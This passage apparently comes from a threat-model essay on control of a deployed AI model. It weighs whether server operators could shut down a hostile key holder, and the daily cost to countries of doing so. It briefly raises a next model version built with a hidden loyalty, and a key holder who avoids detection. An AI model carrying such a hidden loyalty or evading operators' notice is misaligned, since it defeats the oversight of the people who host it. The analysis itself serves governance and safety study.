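The 5% assumes that the hosts do nothing. A key holder cannot run the model on servers that their operators have switched off, so ten operators could defeat a hostile key holder in an afternoon. They would first need to notice the problem, which is difficult if the key holder makes no open threats and has given the next version a hidden loyalty. They would also need to manage without the model. In the earlier example, a country with a tested open-weight substitute would lose $0.3 million a day if it switched off its servers. A country whose hospitals depended on a single supplier would lose $2 million a day, and would probably wait longer before acting.
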